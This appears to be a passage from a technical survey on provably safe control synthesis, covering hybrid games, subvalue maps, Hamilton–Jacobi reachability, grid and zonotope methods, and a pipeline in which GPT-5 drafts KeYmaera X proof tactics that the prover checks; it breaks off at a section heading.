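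Classical robust control, which took shape from the late 1970s, is mostly about the size of errors. Its best-known method is H∞ ("H-infinity") control. It measures a disturbance by its energy, the sum of its squared values over time, and does the same for the resulting error, which may combine deviation from a target with control effort. The aim is to minimise the largest possible ratio between the two. Designers often settle for keeping the ratio below a chosen bound, as *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) does in training a quadrotor controller. If z is the error, w the disturbance and γ the bound, the requirement is

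Σ|z|² ≤ γ² Σ|w|² for every disturbance w of finite energy.

This is a worst-case requirement, since one controller must work for every such disturbance. *Beyond Quadratic Costs* (2025) defines the problem as finding controllers that meet a performance bound in all these cases, where each control value may depend only on the past. Engineers can also weight the signals to specify which disturbances matter most. In *Improving Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Robustness Using Robust Control in Aerial Robotics* (2025), one weight makes the controller resist wind, especially slowly changing wind, and another limits the effect of sensor noise.

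Even with a bound on this ratio, a stronger gust may push a drone further off course. To rule out a collision with a wall, an engineer must also assume a limit on the wind's energy and work out how far the drone can drift as a result. The approach in this section is to specify a set of forbidden states and a range of disturbances, then look for the states from which the controller can avoid the forbidden ones.

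### Hybrid games

A *hybrid game* is a hybrid program whose choices are divided between two players. The controller player makes the decisions that the robot's software can make. The environment player makes all the others, such as the strength of the wind, the movements of another vehicle or exactly when the software next runs. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) introduced the logic of that name, the extension of dL that the previous section used to state CESAR's ideal solution.

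An analysis can treat these uncertainties as an opponent even when, like the wind, they have no hostile intent. Platzer gives the example of a robot that meets a second robot whose program and goal it does not know. The only safe assumption is that the second robot may do anything it is physically capable of. The analysis therefore treats the two as competitors, even if neither has any reason to obstruct the other.

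The literature calls the players Angel and Demon, and CESAR and later work by the same group assign these names to the controller and the environment in opposite ways. The symbols change sides with the names. The previous section used ∩ for the controller's choices, whereas from here on ∪ belongs to the controller and ∩ to the environment:

| Decision | Made by the controller | Made by the environment |
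|---|---|---|
| which of two programs runs | `α ∪ β` | `α ∩ β` |
| what value x takes | `x := *` | `x := ⊗` |
| how long a motion lasts | `{x′ = f(x) & Q}` | `{x′ = f(x) & Q}^d` |
| how often a loop repeats | `α*` | `α^×` |

Each player also has a test. If Q is false, the controller loses immediately in `?Q` and the environment loses immediately in `!Q`. A player who must move but has no permitted move also loses, so a controller with no available action does not count as vacuously safe.

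The formula `⟨α⟩P` now means that the controller has a *winning strategy*, a way to make its choices in the game α so that P is true at the end whatever the environment does. If the environment has no choices in α, this reduces to the earlier meaning, that at least one run ends in P. The formula `[α]P` means that the environment has a strategy for reaching P. Platzer proved that from every state exactly one of the players can win, so if the controller cannot guarantee safety, the environment can force a violation.

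The train with unreliable brakes becomes the following game:

```
( ( a := A  ∪  ( a := ⊗ ; !(−B ≤ a ∧ a ≤ −0.8·B) ) ) ;
  t := 0 ;
  { p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 }^d
)^×
```

The controller decides whether to accelerate or brake. If it brakes, the environment picks the actual deceleration, between 80% and 100% of B. As in CESAR's games, the environment also controls the timing and the number of rounds.

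In a proof, `x := *` becomes "there is a value of x" and `x := ⊗` becomes "for every value of x", while ∪ becomes "or" and ∩ becomes "and". The order of the program's steps determines the order of the quantifiers. Here the deceleration comes after the decision to brake, so the decision has to work for every deceleration in the range.

The spare distance that the proof needs is now d = e − p − v²/(1.6·B), which allows for the weakest brakes. If the train brakes at some rate b in the permitted range, the calculation from the first section gives

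d′ = −v + v·b/(0.8·B),

which is never negative, because b is at least 0.8·B. A train that starts with spare distance therefore keeps it, whatever deceleration the environment picks.

In this model, the deceleration stays constant between decisions, but real wind and friction change continuously. Ordinary hybrid games cannot express this, because the only choice made while a differential equation runs is when to stop it, and only one player makes that choice. Platzer's *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) extends them to let both players feed values into the equation throughout the motion. The argument above still works for the train, because the inequality for d′ holds at every instant. More complicated systems need the extension's own proof rules.

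*Differential Game Logic for Hybrid Games* describes the KeYmaera X prover's support for this logic and for a constructive variant in which a proof yields a program that wins the game. A single winning program is not enough for a control envelope, which must record every choice that still allows the controller to win.

### Subvalue maps

The *subvalue map*, which Kabra and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on hybrid games, assigns to each point in a hybrid game a formula for states from which the controller is known to win the rest of the game. At each decision, the controller may choose any option that leads to the next point in a state that satisfies that point's formula. The map thereby defines a control envelope for programs of any shape, including those with nested loops. It is called "sub" because a formula may leave out some states from which the controller could win.

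A subvalue map is similar to the value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates how much reward a learner can still expect from each state. The map contains formulas instead of estimates, so a prover can check it, and it covers infinitely many states and parameter values.

The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, where the formula is the goal. At an assignment, it substitutes the assigned value into the formula that comes after. When the controller chooses a value, the algorithm checks whether a suitable one exists. If the environment decides how long a motion lasts, the later formula must be true at every moment when the motion could stop. Quantifier elimination turns the result of each step back into plain arithmetic. If a differential equation has no convenient solution, the algorithm can use a stricter formula that it can prove, and the finished map is still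 sound.

Kabra and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Its variables are a position x, a velocity v and an increment a, and the controller's goal is x > 0:

```
( ( (v := v + a)*  ∪  ( v := v − 1 ; a := * ) ) ;
  { x′ = v }^d
)^×
```

In each round, the controller has two options. It can add a to the velocity as many times as it likes, or it can reduce the velocity by 1 and give a any new value. Then the environment lets x move at velocity v for as long as it likes, and decides whether there is another round. The finished map is as follows:

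| Point in the game | Formula |
|---|---|
| end | x > 0 |
| before the motion | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 |
| before `a := *` | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 |
| before `v := v − 1` | x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 1 |
| before each single addition `v := v + a` | x > 0 ∧ (v + a ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) |
| start of the repeated addition | x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) |
| start of a round | x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) |

The motion is the dangerous part, because if v is negative, the environment can let it continue until x falls to zero. The controller must therefore ensure that v ≥ 0 when the motion begins. The second option reduces v by 1, so it requires v ≥ 1 beforehand. The first option works if v ≥ 0 already, because the controller may choose not to add a at all. It also works if v is negative and a is positive, because adding a enough times makes v non-negative.

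When x = 4, v = −3 and a = 2, the map permits the first option but not the second. After one addition the velocity is −1, so the controller is not yet allowed to stop. After two it is 1, and the controller may stop or keep adding. If a were 0 instead, the controller would already have lost. It could still take the second option and set a to a large number, but the velocity would be −4 during the next motion, and the environment could bring x below zero before the controller could use the new a.

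### Guessing the formula for a loop

The backward calculation gets stuck at the outer loop. The formula at the end of a round must guarantee a win in all later rounds, so it depends on the formula at the start of a round, which the algorithm has not yet computed. Repeating the calculation does not help in general, because computing the winning states of a hybrid game can take infinitely many steps, as Platzer showed.

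The algorithm therefore guesses a loop invariant, computes the map for the loop body as if the guess were right, and then checks the guess. If the environment controls the loop, the invariant must imply both the goal, because the environment may stop the loop, and the formula for the start of the body, because the environment may continue the loop. If the check fails, the algorithm tries another guess.

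The tool finds its guesses by rewriting the game into a simpler one without loops. In the example, it replaces the repeated addition with a single step in which the controller picks a number n ≥ 0 and adds a·n to v. It also replaces the outer loop with one round whose motion may last indefinitely. Solving this simpler game gives x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0), which passes the check. Other rewrites unroll a loop a fixed number of times or, as in CESAR, replace a control loop with one long motion. CESAR needed action permanence to justify that replacement, but it isn't required here because at worst a bad rewrite produces a guess that fails the check.

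As with CESAR, a map is as permissive as possible if the environment can win from every state that the map leaves out. The algorithm can find the states from which the environment wins by solving the same game from the environment's side, with the opposite goal. In the example, the environment wins exactly when x ≤ 0, or when v is negative and a is not positive, so the table above is as permissive as possible.

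Every hybrid game has a best map, but a controller cannot use it directly because the map's formulas contain the whole remaining game. Kabra and colleagues therefore restrict their tool to quantifier-free polynomial equations and inequalities, which may exclude some safe states.

### Keeping the controller from getting stuck

A map can satisfy the definition so far and still be useless. Suppose the formula for the repeated addition in the example is replaced with "false". The map still lists no losing state as winning, so it contains no wrong statement. But a controller that starts a round with x = 1 and v = 0 has no permitted action, even though the map lists this state as winning. The map always forbids the first option, and it forbids the second here because v is below 1. Repeating the addition zero times would have been safe.

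Kabra and colleagues therefore require an *inductive* subvalue map, whose formulas must satisfy certain implications. Where the controller chooses between two branches, the formula at the choice must imply that the formula of at least one branch is true. Where the environment chooses, the formula at the choice must imply that both are true. In the example, x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0) must imply that the controller may take the first or the second option, and it does.

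Loops that the controller ends itself need an additional condition. For example, a controller may add 1 to x or subtract 1 from x any number of times, and it wins if it stops with x ≥ 0. If x is −1 and the map permits only subtraction, the controller always has a permitted action, but each one moves x further from the goal. An inductive map must therefore let the controller leave the loop in finitely many rounds, using only permitted actions.

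A controller that starts in a permitted state and follows an inductive map cannot lose. But it must use the exit at some point, because the map in the example allows it to keep adding a positive a forever, and then the round never ends. According to the abstract published by SPLASH (2026), the conference where the work appeared in October 2026, a player who follows the map never loses, but only finite ways of following it count as solutions.

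### Results on control problems

Kabra and colleagues tested their tool on five new problems that CESAR cannot express or solve. NYCS, an existing tool for hybrid games, cannot solve them either, because it needs concrete numbers in place of symbols such as A, B and T.

| Problem | Task | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Event-triggered train | decide at what moment to interrupt the motion and brake | 23 |
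| Infinite track | circulate forever on a closed track without leaving it | 233 |
| Surgical robot | keep a tool on the permitted side of a plane while a surgeon pushes it | 168 |
| Highway driving | follow a car that may brake suddenly | 91 |
| Reach-avoid robot | reach a target area without leaving the safe area | 21 |

The event-triggered train's controller can react at exactly the right moment, so it may let the train run until the distance to e has almost shrunk to the braking distance. In the running example, with reliable brakes and a speed of 20 m/s, it can accelerate until just over 200 metres remain, whereas the controller that may go two seconds without reacting needs 261.5 metres. The model must also prevent the controller from interrupting the motion infinitely often within one second, because the train would then never reach the dangerous moment. Kabra and colleagues do this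 by requiring at least one unit of time to pass in each round of the outer loop.

The vehicle on the infinite track can drive in four directions but never stop, so it has to keep turning forever, like the circling car that CESAR could not handle. The new tool finds a safe strategy from every point of the track, assuming the vehicle covers less than half the track's width between two decisions.

In the surgical problem, the environment chooses how fast the surgeon's force on the tool changes, with no limit on the rate. The controller then picks a damping factor g ≥ 0, and the tool moves at a speed proportional to g times the force. Every position on the permitted side of the plane is winning, because g = 0 stops the tool completely. The map is useful to the surgeon because it also permits a range of larger factors, which let the tool move freely when the plane is far away.

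On CESAR's eight benchmark problems, the new tool finds the same envelopes in almost the same time. Its times ranged from 12 seconds for the train to 311 seconds for the coolant system, while CESAR took 15 and 312 seconds in the same comparison. The results are similar partly because the new tool uses CESAR's rewriting to guess invariants for these problems.

The new tool's least favourable results come from 25 randomly generated quadcopter problems. The quadcopter always flies forward, can only climb or descend, and must keep to each choice for at least a second. It has to reach a target zone without hitting the floor or any of up to five obstacles. NYCS solved all 25 problems. The new tool solved 17 and ran out of time after 20 minutes on each of the other eight, all of which had two or more obstacles. Obstacles are harder in combination because they can create further unsafe regions between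 them. One solved problem has a triangle of empty air in which the quadcopter hits an obstacle if it climbs and the floor if it descends.

The quadcopter problems had fixed speeds and obstacle positions, as NYCS requires. NYCS represents sets of states as polytopes, shapes with flat sides, which suit such problems well. With a symbolic solution, an engineer can insert the value of B for a new train without solving the game again. Another way to deal with unknown parameters is to compute the controller during operation, once they are known. *Solvability of Approximate Reach-Avoid Games* (2025) concerns such controllers, and *A Parametric Model for Near-Optimal Online Synthesis with Robust Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2025) tries the idea on a simulated aerial vehicle, using a discretised version of the game. This approach requires computation during flight.

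Kabra and colleagues chose simple motion for the five new problems because quantifier elimination would otherwise take too long. The group later tried the 2025 tool on five harder problems in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*. The tool solved none of them and would have needed new rewriting rules for each.

### How much disturbance the guarantee covers

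These results are better evidence for the method's flexibility than for its robustness. In the reach-avoid robot and quadcopter problems, the environment makes no decisions. In the event-triggered train problem, it chooses only the number of rounds, and in the infinite track problem, it also chooses how long each stretch of motion lasts. Only the surgical and highway models contain a disturbance in the ordinary sense, and in both the environment moves first.

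The order of moves matters a great deal in the highway example. In each round, the lead car chooses its acceleration, and the following car's controller then chooses its own. The tool finds that the controller can avoid a collision whenever its car is behind the lead car and no faster. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s one metre apart meet this condition. The controller can immediately copy every acceleration of the lead car, so the gap never shrinks.

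A real car can detect that the car ahead is braking only after the braking has begun. If the follower reacts half a second late and then brakes equally hard, it travels 15 metres further than the lead car before it stops, so it will crash if the gap was one metre. The proof is correct for the game as written, but in each round of that game the controller knows the disturbance before it chooses, which is the easier order of quantifiers. In the robust version, the lead car would choose after the controller, and the condition would include a minimum gap.

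The same condition is also too strict in one respect. It excludes a follower at 31 m/s who is half a kilometre behind a car at 30 m/s, although any driver could avoid a collision there. This happens because the model doesn't keep a braking car at rest once it has stopped. The lead car can brake into reverse at nearly full strength for minutes, and a follower with the same braking limit cannot lose its extra speed before the gap closes. The train model avoids this problem by including v ≥ 0 in the domain of the motion.

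Sensor errors raise a similar issue. In Platzer's games, both players know the exact state whenever they move. If a train's measured position may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the engineer has to build this error into the model or add the 5 metres to the guard by hand.

The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside the stated range. A proof that allows for a brake loss of up to 20% may be correct, but if the brakes are 30% weaker than nominal, a train that began to brake just over 250 metres before e needs about 286 metres to stop and overruns e by some 35 metres. Later sections discuss how to notice such mismatches on a real machine.

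Widening the range protects against more disturbances but leaves fewer permitted actions. If the model allows the brakes to lose half their strength, the train needs 400 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If they may lose 90%, it needs 2 kilometres. If they may fail completely, no distance is enough, so a moving train never has a permitted action, and the synthesis returns a starting condition that only a stationary train can meet. H∞ control has a comparable limit. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) penalises the disturbance for its energy. Lowering the penalty makes the disturbance more powerful and the controller more cautious. Below a certain penalty, no controller can keep the worst-case cost finite.

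When the disturbance is another vehicle, the worst case may also be implausible. Butte and Platzer (2025), in *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic*, point out that a pilot who strays into another aircraft's path does not want a collision either, so treating the pilot as an opponent is safe but needlessly restrictive. In their logic, each player has its own goal and helps the other whenever this does not endanger that goal. Some situations that would be lost against a true opponent can therefore be proved safe. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* takes a middle course by also penalising the other agents for departing from the policies the controller expects them to follow.

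Both approaches replace a limit on what the other vehicle *can* do with an assumption about what it *will* do, and the assumption is harder to check. Butte and Platzer warn that an accident can still happen if each side relies on the other to prevent it. For example, two pilots on a collision course may both have room to turn away but fly straight on because each relies on the other to turn.

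## Turning numerically computed safe sets into proofs

Quantifier elimination makes symbolic synthesis slow when the motion is complicated. Control engineers more often compute safe sets numerically. They give every parameter a fixed value, run a program that finds the safe states, and store the answer as a table or a geometric shape. Numerical methods can handle motion that has no closed-form solution, but they approximate the motion and round the arithmetic, so their output is not yet a proof.

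### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the states from which a disturbance can force a failure no matter what the controller does. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists its inputs as the equations of motion, the actuator limits, the states that count as failure and, optionally, bounds on the disturbances. For each state, the method computes a number V that measures how close the system will come to failure under the best control and the worst disturbance. The controller can prevent a failure exactly where V is positive.

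For the train, the distance to failure is d, the distance left before e. If the brakes have a nominal strength of 1 m/s² but may be 20% weaker, then V = d − v²/1.6. A train at 20 m/s with 230 metres left has V = −20, which is the 20-metre overrun from the previous section.

Most systems have no such formula, so a solver has to calculate V from a partial differential equation. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) state it in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* in essentially this form:

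∂V/∂t + min(0, max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w)) = 0

Here f gives the motion under control input u and disturbance w, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes along that motion. The maximum comes before the minimum, so the disturbance may respond to the controller's choice, as robust control requires. The solver starts at the end of a chosen time span, where V is the distance to failure, and works backwards in small steps. The "min(0, …)" stops V from rising as the solver works backwards, so a collision still counts even if the robot would have moved clear afterwards.

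The solver returns the set of states where V ≤ 0, called the *backward reachable tube*, and a policy that picks the best u in each state. If the time span is unlimited, the states outside the tube form a controllable invariant, as *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes. The equation is for a controller that can react at every instant, so one that acts only every two seconds needs an extra margin, as in the train example.

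### A finite grid and a discrete game

*Grid abstraction* replaces the continuous system with a finite one. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes three stages.

In the abstraction stage, a program divides the state space into cells and chooses a finite list of control inputs. For each cell and input, it computes every cell that the system could be in one sampling period later. For example, one cell of the train's state space has d between 200 and 210 metres and v between 19 and 20 m/s. After one second of braking at 1 m/s², the speed is between 18 and 19 m/s and d is between 180.5 and 191.5 metres. With cells 10 metres long, the train may be in either of two cells.

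The synthesis stage solves a game on these cells, in which the controller picks the input and the environment picks one of the possible next cells. The program starts with all safe cells and repeatedly removes those in which every input might lead outside the remaining set. When no more cells can be removed, those left are winning. In the refinement stage, the robot measures its state, looks up the corresponding cell in a table and applies one of the inputs listed there, so the table serves as a control envelope.

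Each step adds some pessimism. In the example, d can vary over 11 metres after one second, but the two cells together span 20 metres, and the next step has to allow for all 20. Smaller cells reduce this pessimism, but more of them are needed. With 100 cells per axis, two dimensions need 10⁴ cells and three need 10⁶. A drone's position and velocity make six dimensions, which need 10¹² cells, and storing one 8-byte number for each takes 8 terabytes. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and would need 10²⁸ cells.

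Better-shaped cells help only up to a point. In *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) prove that a given average accuracy requires a minimum number of cells, however one draws them. In the bound they build on, halving the error in n dimensions takes 2ⁿ times as many cells, or 64 times as many for the drone. Their result covers systems without a control input.

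### How numerical errors weaken the guarantee

A finite time horizon can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose a solver looks ahead 10 seconds, and a train starts braking fully at 20 m/s, 160 metres before e. After 10 seconds it has covered 150 metres and has not reached e, so the solver counts the starting state as safe. But the train is still moving at 10 m/s and needs another 50 metres to stop, with only 10 metres left. To rule out this error, the computation must continue until the set stops changing, or a separate argument must show that the set is a controllable invariant.

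Discretisation error is harder to control. In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point out that standard Hamilton–Jacobi solvers become exact only as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. At any nonzero spacing, the computed set may be too large in some places and too small in others.

Their own method computes a lower and an upper bound on V for each cell. It simulates one step from the centre of the cell and enlarges the result by the greatest distance that one step can drive neighbouring states apart. The controller can win from every state in the cell if the lower bound is positive, and from none of them if the upper bound is zero or negative. The program splits cells that it cannot classify and tries again.

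On three systems with two to four state variables, this method classified between 88% and 98% of the state space in 5 to 32 minutes. On a bicycle model with five variables, it had classified only 11.5% after eight rounds of splitting and ran out of memory, at 18 gigabytes, in the ninth. ROCS 2.0, an older tool, also accounts for discretisation soundly. On a three-variable car model at a comparable resolution, it took 18 seconds, compared with under 3 seconds for the new method, and certified a smaller winning region.

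Both results apply only at the sampling instants. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and checks its position every half second travels a metre between checks, so it could hit a narrow post without any sampled state being unsafe. *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) notes that traditional grid abstraction also gives no guarantee between samples. Tabbara and colleagues also calculated each step with ordinary numerical integration. They name two solvers, CAPD and VNODE-LP, that would bound the integration error.

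Rounding errors are usually tiny, since ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits. They matter most when a program searches for the largest possible safe set, because the program enlarges the set until the set reaches its limits, where a rounding error can decide whether a condition holds. *Interval arithmetic* handles this by calculating a lower and an upper bound for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. Even a sound algorithm can have a faulty implementation, though, as Qian and Platzer found with Flow* and JuliaReach.

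### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* is a shape defined by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₖ, called generators. It contains all points c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₖgₖ with every λ between −1 and 1. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. Storing a six-dimensional zonotope with 20 generators takes 126 numbers, whereas the drone's grid has 10¹² cells.

Zonotopes are also easy to move forward in time. In 0.1 seconds, a mass with no force acting on it moves from position x to x + 0.1v, while its velocity v stays the same. To move a set of such states, a program applies this rule to the centre and to each generator. The square with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) becomes the parallelogram with generators (1, 0) and (0.1, 1). Disturbances and linearisation errors add further generators. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*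 that the computation required by many such methods grows polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas for Hamilton–Jacobi methods it grows exponentially. They also observe that nobody has formally verified a zonotope reachability tool. They therefore use an unverified tool to compute a candidate safe region, then prove the required properties of that region in dL.

### From a computed region to a dL statement

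The pipeline begins with an existing numerical optimiser, which searches for the largest zonotope of states that satisfies three conditions. From any state in the zonotope, some input must bring the system back into the zonotope after one sampling period. The system must stay within the safety limits throughout that period, and the inputs must be within the actuators' limits. The system may briefly leave the zonotope between samples, which allows a larger zonotope.

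The result is a control envelope E(x, u), itself a zonotope, which specifies the inputs u that are permitted in state x. Unlike CESAR's template, it allows any input from a continuous range. Hellwig and colleagues express the system as a hybrid program that starts with t = 0 and is essentially this:

```
u := * ; ?E(x,u) ;
( ( (?t = Δt ; u := * ; ?E(x,u) ; t := 0)  ∪  ?t ≠ Δt ) ;
  { x′ = f(x,u), t′ = 1  &  t ≤ Δt }
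)*
```

The controller picks a new permitted input whenever a sampling period Δt has passed. The safety claim is that every run stays within the safety limits. Hellwig and colleagues derive a dL rule that reduces this claim to two facts about a single period:

1. From every state and input in E, the motion stays within the safety limits until the period ends.
2. At the end of the period, E permits at least one input in the new state.

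The rule supplies the loop invariant, so a calculation that covers a tenth of a second yields a guarantee without a time limit. The engineer still has to check that E permits an input in every intended starting state, because the safety claim is only vacuously true in states where E permits none.

### The facts that KeYmaera X has to check

To prove both facts, the pipeline encloses the motion in a *Taylor model*, which consists of a polynomial and bounds on its error. For a mass of 1 kg under a constant force, the polynomial for the position is λ₁ + λ₂t + λ₃t²/2, where the λs are the starting position, the starting velocity and the force. The proof that the bounds are correct uses a differential invariant and does not depend on how the polynomial was found. The error starts within the bounds, and as they move apart its rate of change always lies between theirs, so the true motion can never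 cross them.

The proof must still show that the zonotope reached after one period lies inside the original one. Control envelopes usually have ten to twenty generators, which makes the resulting formulas too large for quantifier elimination. The pipeline instead uses a fast numerical solver to find a *witness*, a set of numbers that expresses the inner zonotope in terms of the outer one's generators.

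In one dimension, zonotopes are intervals. For example, an inner interval from 2 to 4 has centre 3 and generator 1, and an outer interval from −1 to 5 has centre 2 and generator 3. The inner generator and the distance between the centres are each 1/3 of the outer generator. These fractions add up to 2/3, which is at most 1, so the inner interval lies inside the outer one. In higher dimensions the witness is a matrix and a vector, but the check is still arithmetic without quantifiers. The condition is only sufficient, so failing to find a witness does not show that the inner zonotope extends outside the outer one.

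A numerical solver might return 0.333 instead of 1/3, and the generators would no longer match exactly. Solving with exact fractions would be orders of magnitude slower. Hellwig and colleagues therefore prove a version of the rule that tolerates a small mismatch if the sum of the fractions stays below 1 by a correspondingly larger margin. In the example, the mismatch is 0.001, so the sum has to stay below about 0.9997. The pipeline converts the solver's numbers to exact fractions, and KeYmaera X can then check the inequalities.

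### Two examples with two state variables each

Hellwig and colleagues tried the pipeline on two small systems, both with a sampling period of 0.1. The first is a 1 kg mass that must stay within 1 metre of the origin and below 1 m/s, using a force of at most 1 newton. The second is a standard jet engine model with a cubic equation for the mass flow.

The nonlinear equation makes the enclosure much looser. For the mass, the error bound on the position after one period is about a ten-millionth of a metre. For the jet engine, the bound on the mass flow is nearly 0.03, although the flow is only allowed to vary between −0.2 and 0.2.

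Neither example has a complete machine-checked proof. Hellwig and colleagues checked the final containments by eye on a plot, although they note that the witness rule would give a formal proof. They report no running times or failed attempts.

The differential equation in the printed dL model also omits the disturbances. The optimiser's problem for the mass includes a disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s in the rate at which its position changes, which can shift the mass by a centimetre in one period. The error bound is about 100,000 times too small to cover the disturbance, so a finished proof of this model would cover only the undisturbed mass. One possible repair is to treat the disturbance as another unknown alongside the λs, at least if it stays constant during each period.

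The rules hold in any dimension, and checking a witness should still take little computation as the number of variables grows. But results on two systems with two variables each give no evidence of how the pipeline performs on a robot arm.

### Robots with more dimensions

Neural networks can store V without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) trains such networks on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. But a trained network comes with no bound on its error, and proving one takes a lot of computation. Solanki and colleagues used an SMT solver to prove that a network satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation up to a small residual. Their bound on the error in V grows with the time horizon, so it gives no guarantee for unlimited time. For a network with 16 neurons, a system with two state variables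 and a horizon of 1, the solver needed about an hour and a half to certify an error of 0.243. When the solver tried to certify 0.2187, it found a counterexample, and further training could not remove the problem.

Another approach is to compute the safe set for a simpler model of the robot, as *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) does for a Franka arm with seven joints. A torque controller cancels most of the arm's own dynamics, so that the hand behaves like a point mass that follows acceleration commands. The grid then covers only the hand's position and velocity, which takes at most six dimensions instead of fourteen. The method treats the remaining tracking error as a bounded disturbance.

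Building the abstraction took 75 seconds and solving the game took another 215. Each decision is then a table lookup that takes about 0.05 milliseconds. In simulation, the arm reached its target in every trial without a safety violation, while four other planning methods had violations in 3.5% to 10% of trials. The team also ran the controller on a real arm, in five scenes with five trials each. A second version recomputes the winning set while the arm moves, because a new obstacle invalidates the old table. If it finds no certified action, the arm holds its position, replans or stops.

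The guarantee covers the hand but not the rest of the arm, so the elbow could still hit something. It also depends on the disturbance bound, which Narendra and colleagues estimated from recorded motions. If the arm tracks its commands worse than it did in those recordings, the proof no longer applies.

### Numerical and symbolic synthesis compared

| | Grid methods | Zonotopes with a dL proof | Symbolic synthesis |
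|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear motion | any equations that a solver can integrate | polynomial enclosures, looser for strongly nonlinear motion | exact if a usable solution exists, otherwise often too strict |
| Dimension | about five or six | many in principle, two tried | few, because of quantifier elimination |
| Unbounded time | only if the computation settles | yes, by induction over periods | yes, by a loop invariant |
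| Symbolic parameters | no | no | yes |
| Software to trust | the whole solver | KeYmaera X's core and its arithmetic | KeYmaera X's core and its arithmetic |

The clearest advantage of formulas is that they can contain symbolic parameters. CESAR's one-line guard for the train covers all values of A, B and T in a given range. A grid would need three more axes to do the same, which would raise the number of cells from 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

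The methods also fail differently. A symbolic tool that cannot solve a problem runs out of time or returns an overly strict envelope. An ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi solver always returns a set, and its output doesn't show whether the grid was fine enough. An independent check is therefore more valuable for numerical results.

Zonotopes are efficient, but they are always convex and symmetric about their centre, so no single zonotope can fill the L-shaped safe set of the corridor robot. A grid can approximate that set, and CESAR describes it exactly. Unlike the hybrid games of Kabra and colleagues, the zonotope pipeline also requires a single differential equation and a controller that acts at fixed intervals.

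## Language models that write the proofs and the control conditions

A proof in dL can cover unlimited time and every value of a parameter at once, but experts have usually had to write the difficult ones. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (March 2026), Kabra and colleagues mention a nuclear power plant cooling system that took a human expert three days to prove safe. They use a language model to write such proofs and KeYmaera X to check everything it writes.

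### What provers manage without a language model

ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for tools that verify hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for theorem provers, none of which used a language model. KeYmaera X ran on most problems in several modes. In the automated mode, it received only the model of the system and the claim to prove. In the scripted mode, it also received a proof script that a person had written for that problem.

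| Problems | Number | Proved automatically | Proved with a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small design examples | 61 | 50 | 60 |
| Nonlinear continuous motion | 141 | 85 | 101 |
| Hybrid games | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Case studies | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The automated result for nonlinear motion improved from 59 in 2025 to 85. The result for the case studies, which come from train control, aircraft collision avoidance and robot collision avoidance, stayed at five of the eight. KeYmaera X had five minutes for each case study, but none of its successful automated proofs took longer than 4.1 seconds, so more computing time would probably not have helped with the other three. With scripts it proved all eight, the slowest in 31 seconds.

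People often contribute only a few formulas to such a proof, but these are the hard part. Another prover in the competition, HHLPy, verified that a control system keeps the water in a tank between two levels. No single invariant worked for the whole system, so its users split the motion into three modes (valve open, closing slowly, closing fast) and wrote invariants for each. HHLPy then generated and proved more than 690 proof obligations without further help.

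KeYmaera X's built-in automation chooses proof rules by the shape of the current goal. When several rules fit, it tries them in an order fixed by its programmers, with a time limit on each. This works for routine steps, but it cannot use an insight into the system's dynamics, for example that two animal populations balance each other at a certain size.

### Propose, run, summarise, try again

Kabra and colleagues' pipeline uses OpenAI's GPT-5 for such insights. It first prompts the model to analyse the game by listing which choices belong to the controller and which to the environment, and describing the regions in which the system behaves differently. The prompt includes one worked example, an analysis of a parachutist that distinguishes falling faster than, exactly at and slower than terminal speed.

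After the analysis, the pipeline repeats three steps until it has a proof or runs out of money:

1. The model writes a *tactic*, a script that tells KeYmaera X which proof rules to apply and with which formulas.
2. KeYmaera X runs the tactic. If the proof is incomplete, it returns the goals that remain or the error that stopped it.
3. The model summarises the attempt. It combines the previous summary with the new tactic and its outcome, and suggests what to try next.

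Few such tactics exist online, so GPT-5 cannot have seen much of the language in training. The prompt therefore contains a short manual. It advises the model to insert print commands so that a failed tactic shows how far the proof got. It also advises against leaving large steps to KeYmaera X's automation, because a proof that spells out its steps is quicker to check and less likely to break when the automation changes. Such breakage occurred in ARCH-COMP, where KeYmaera X proved 96 of the nonlinear problems with hints in 2025 but only 56 in 2026, because a new version of its command-line interface no longer fell back on full automation when a user's tactic failed.

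The pipeline gives the model the summary instead of every previous tactic and all of KeYmaera X's output. Including the full record would be simpler, but it soon becomes long and contains little useful information. Apart from the formula, the instructions are the same for every problem.

### Why a wrong suggestion cannot become a false theorem

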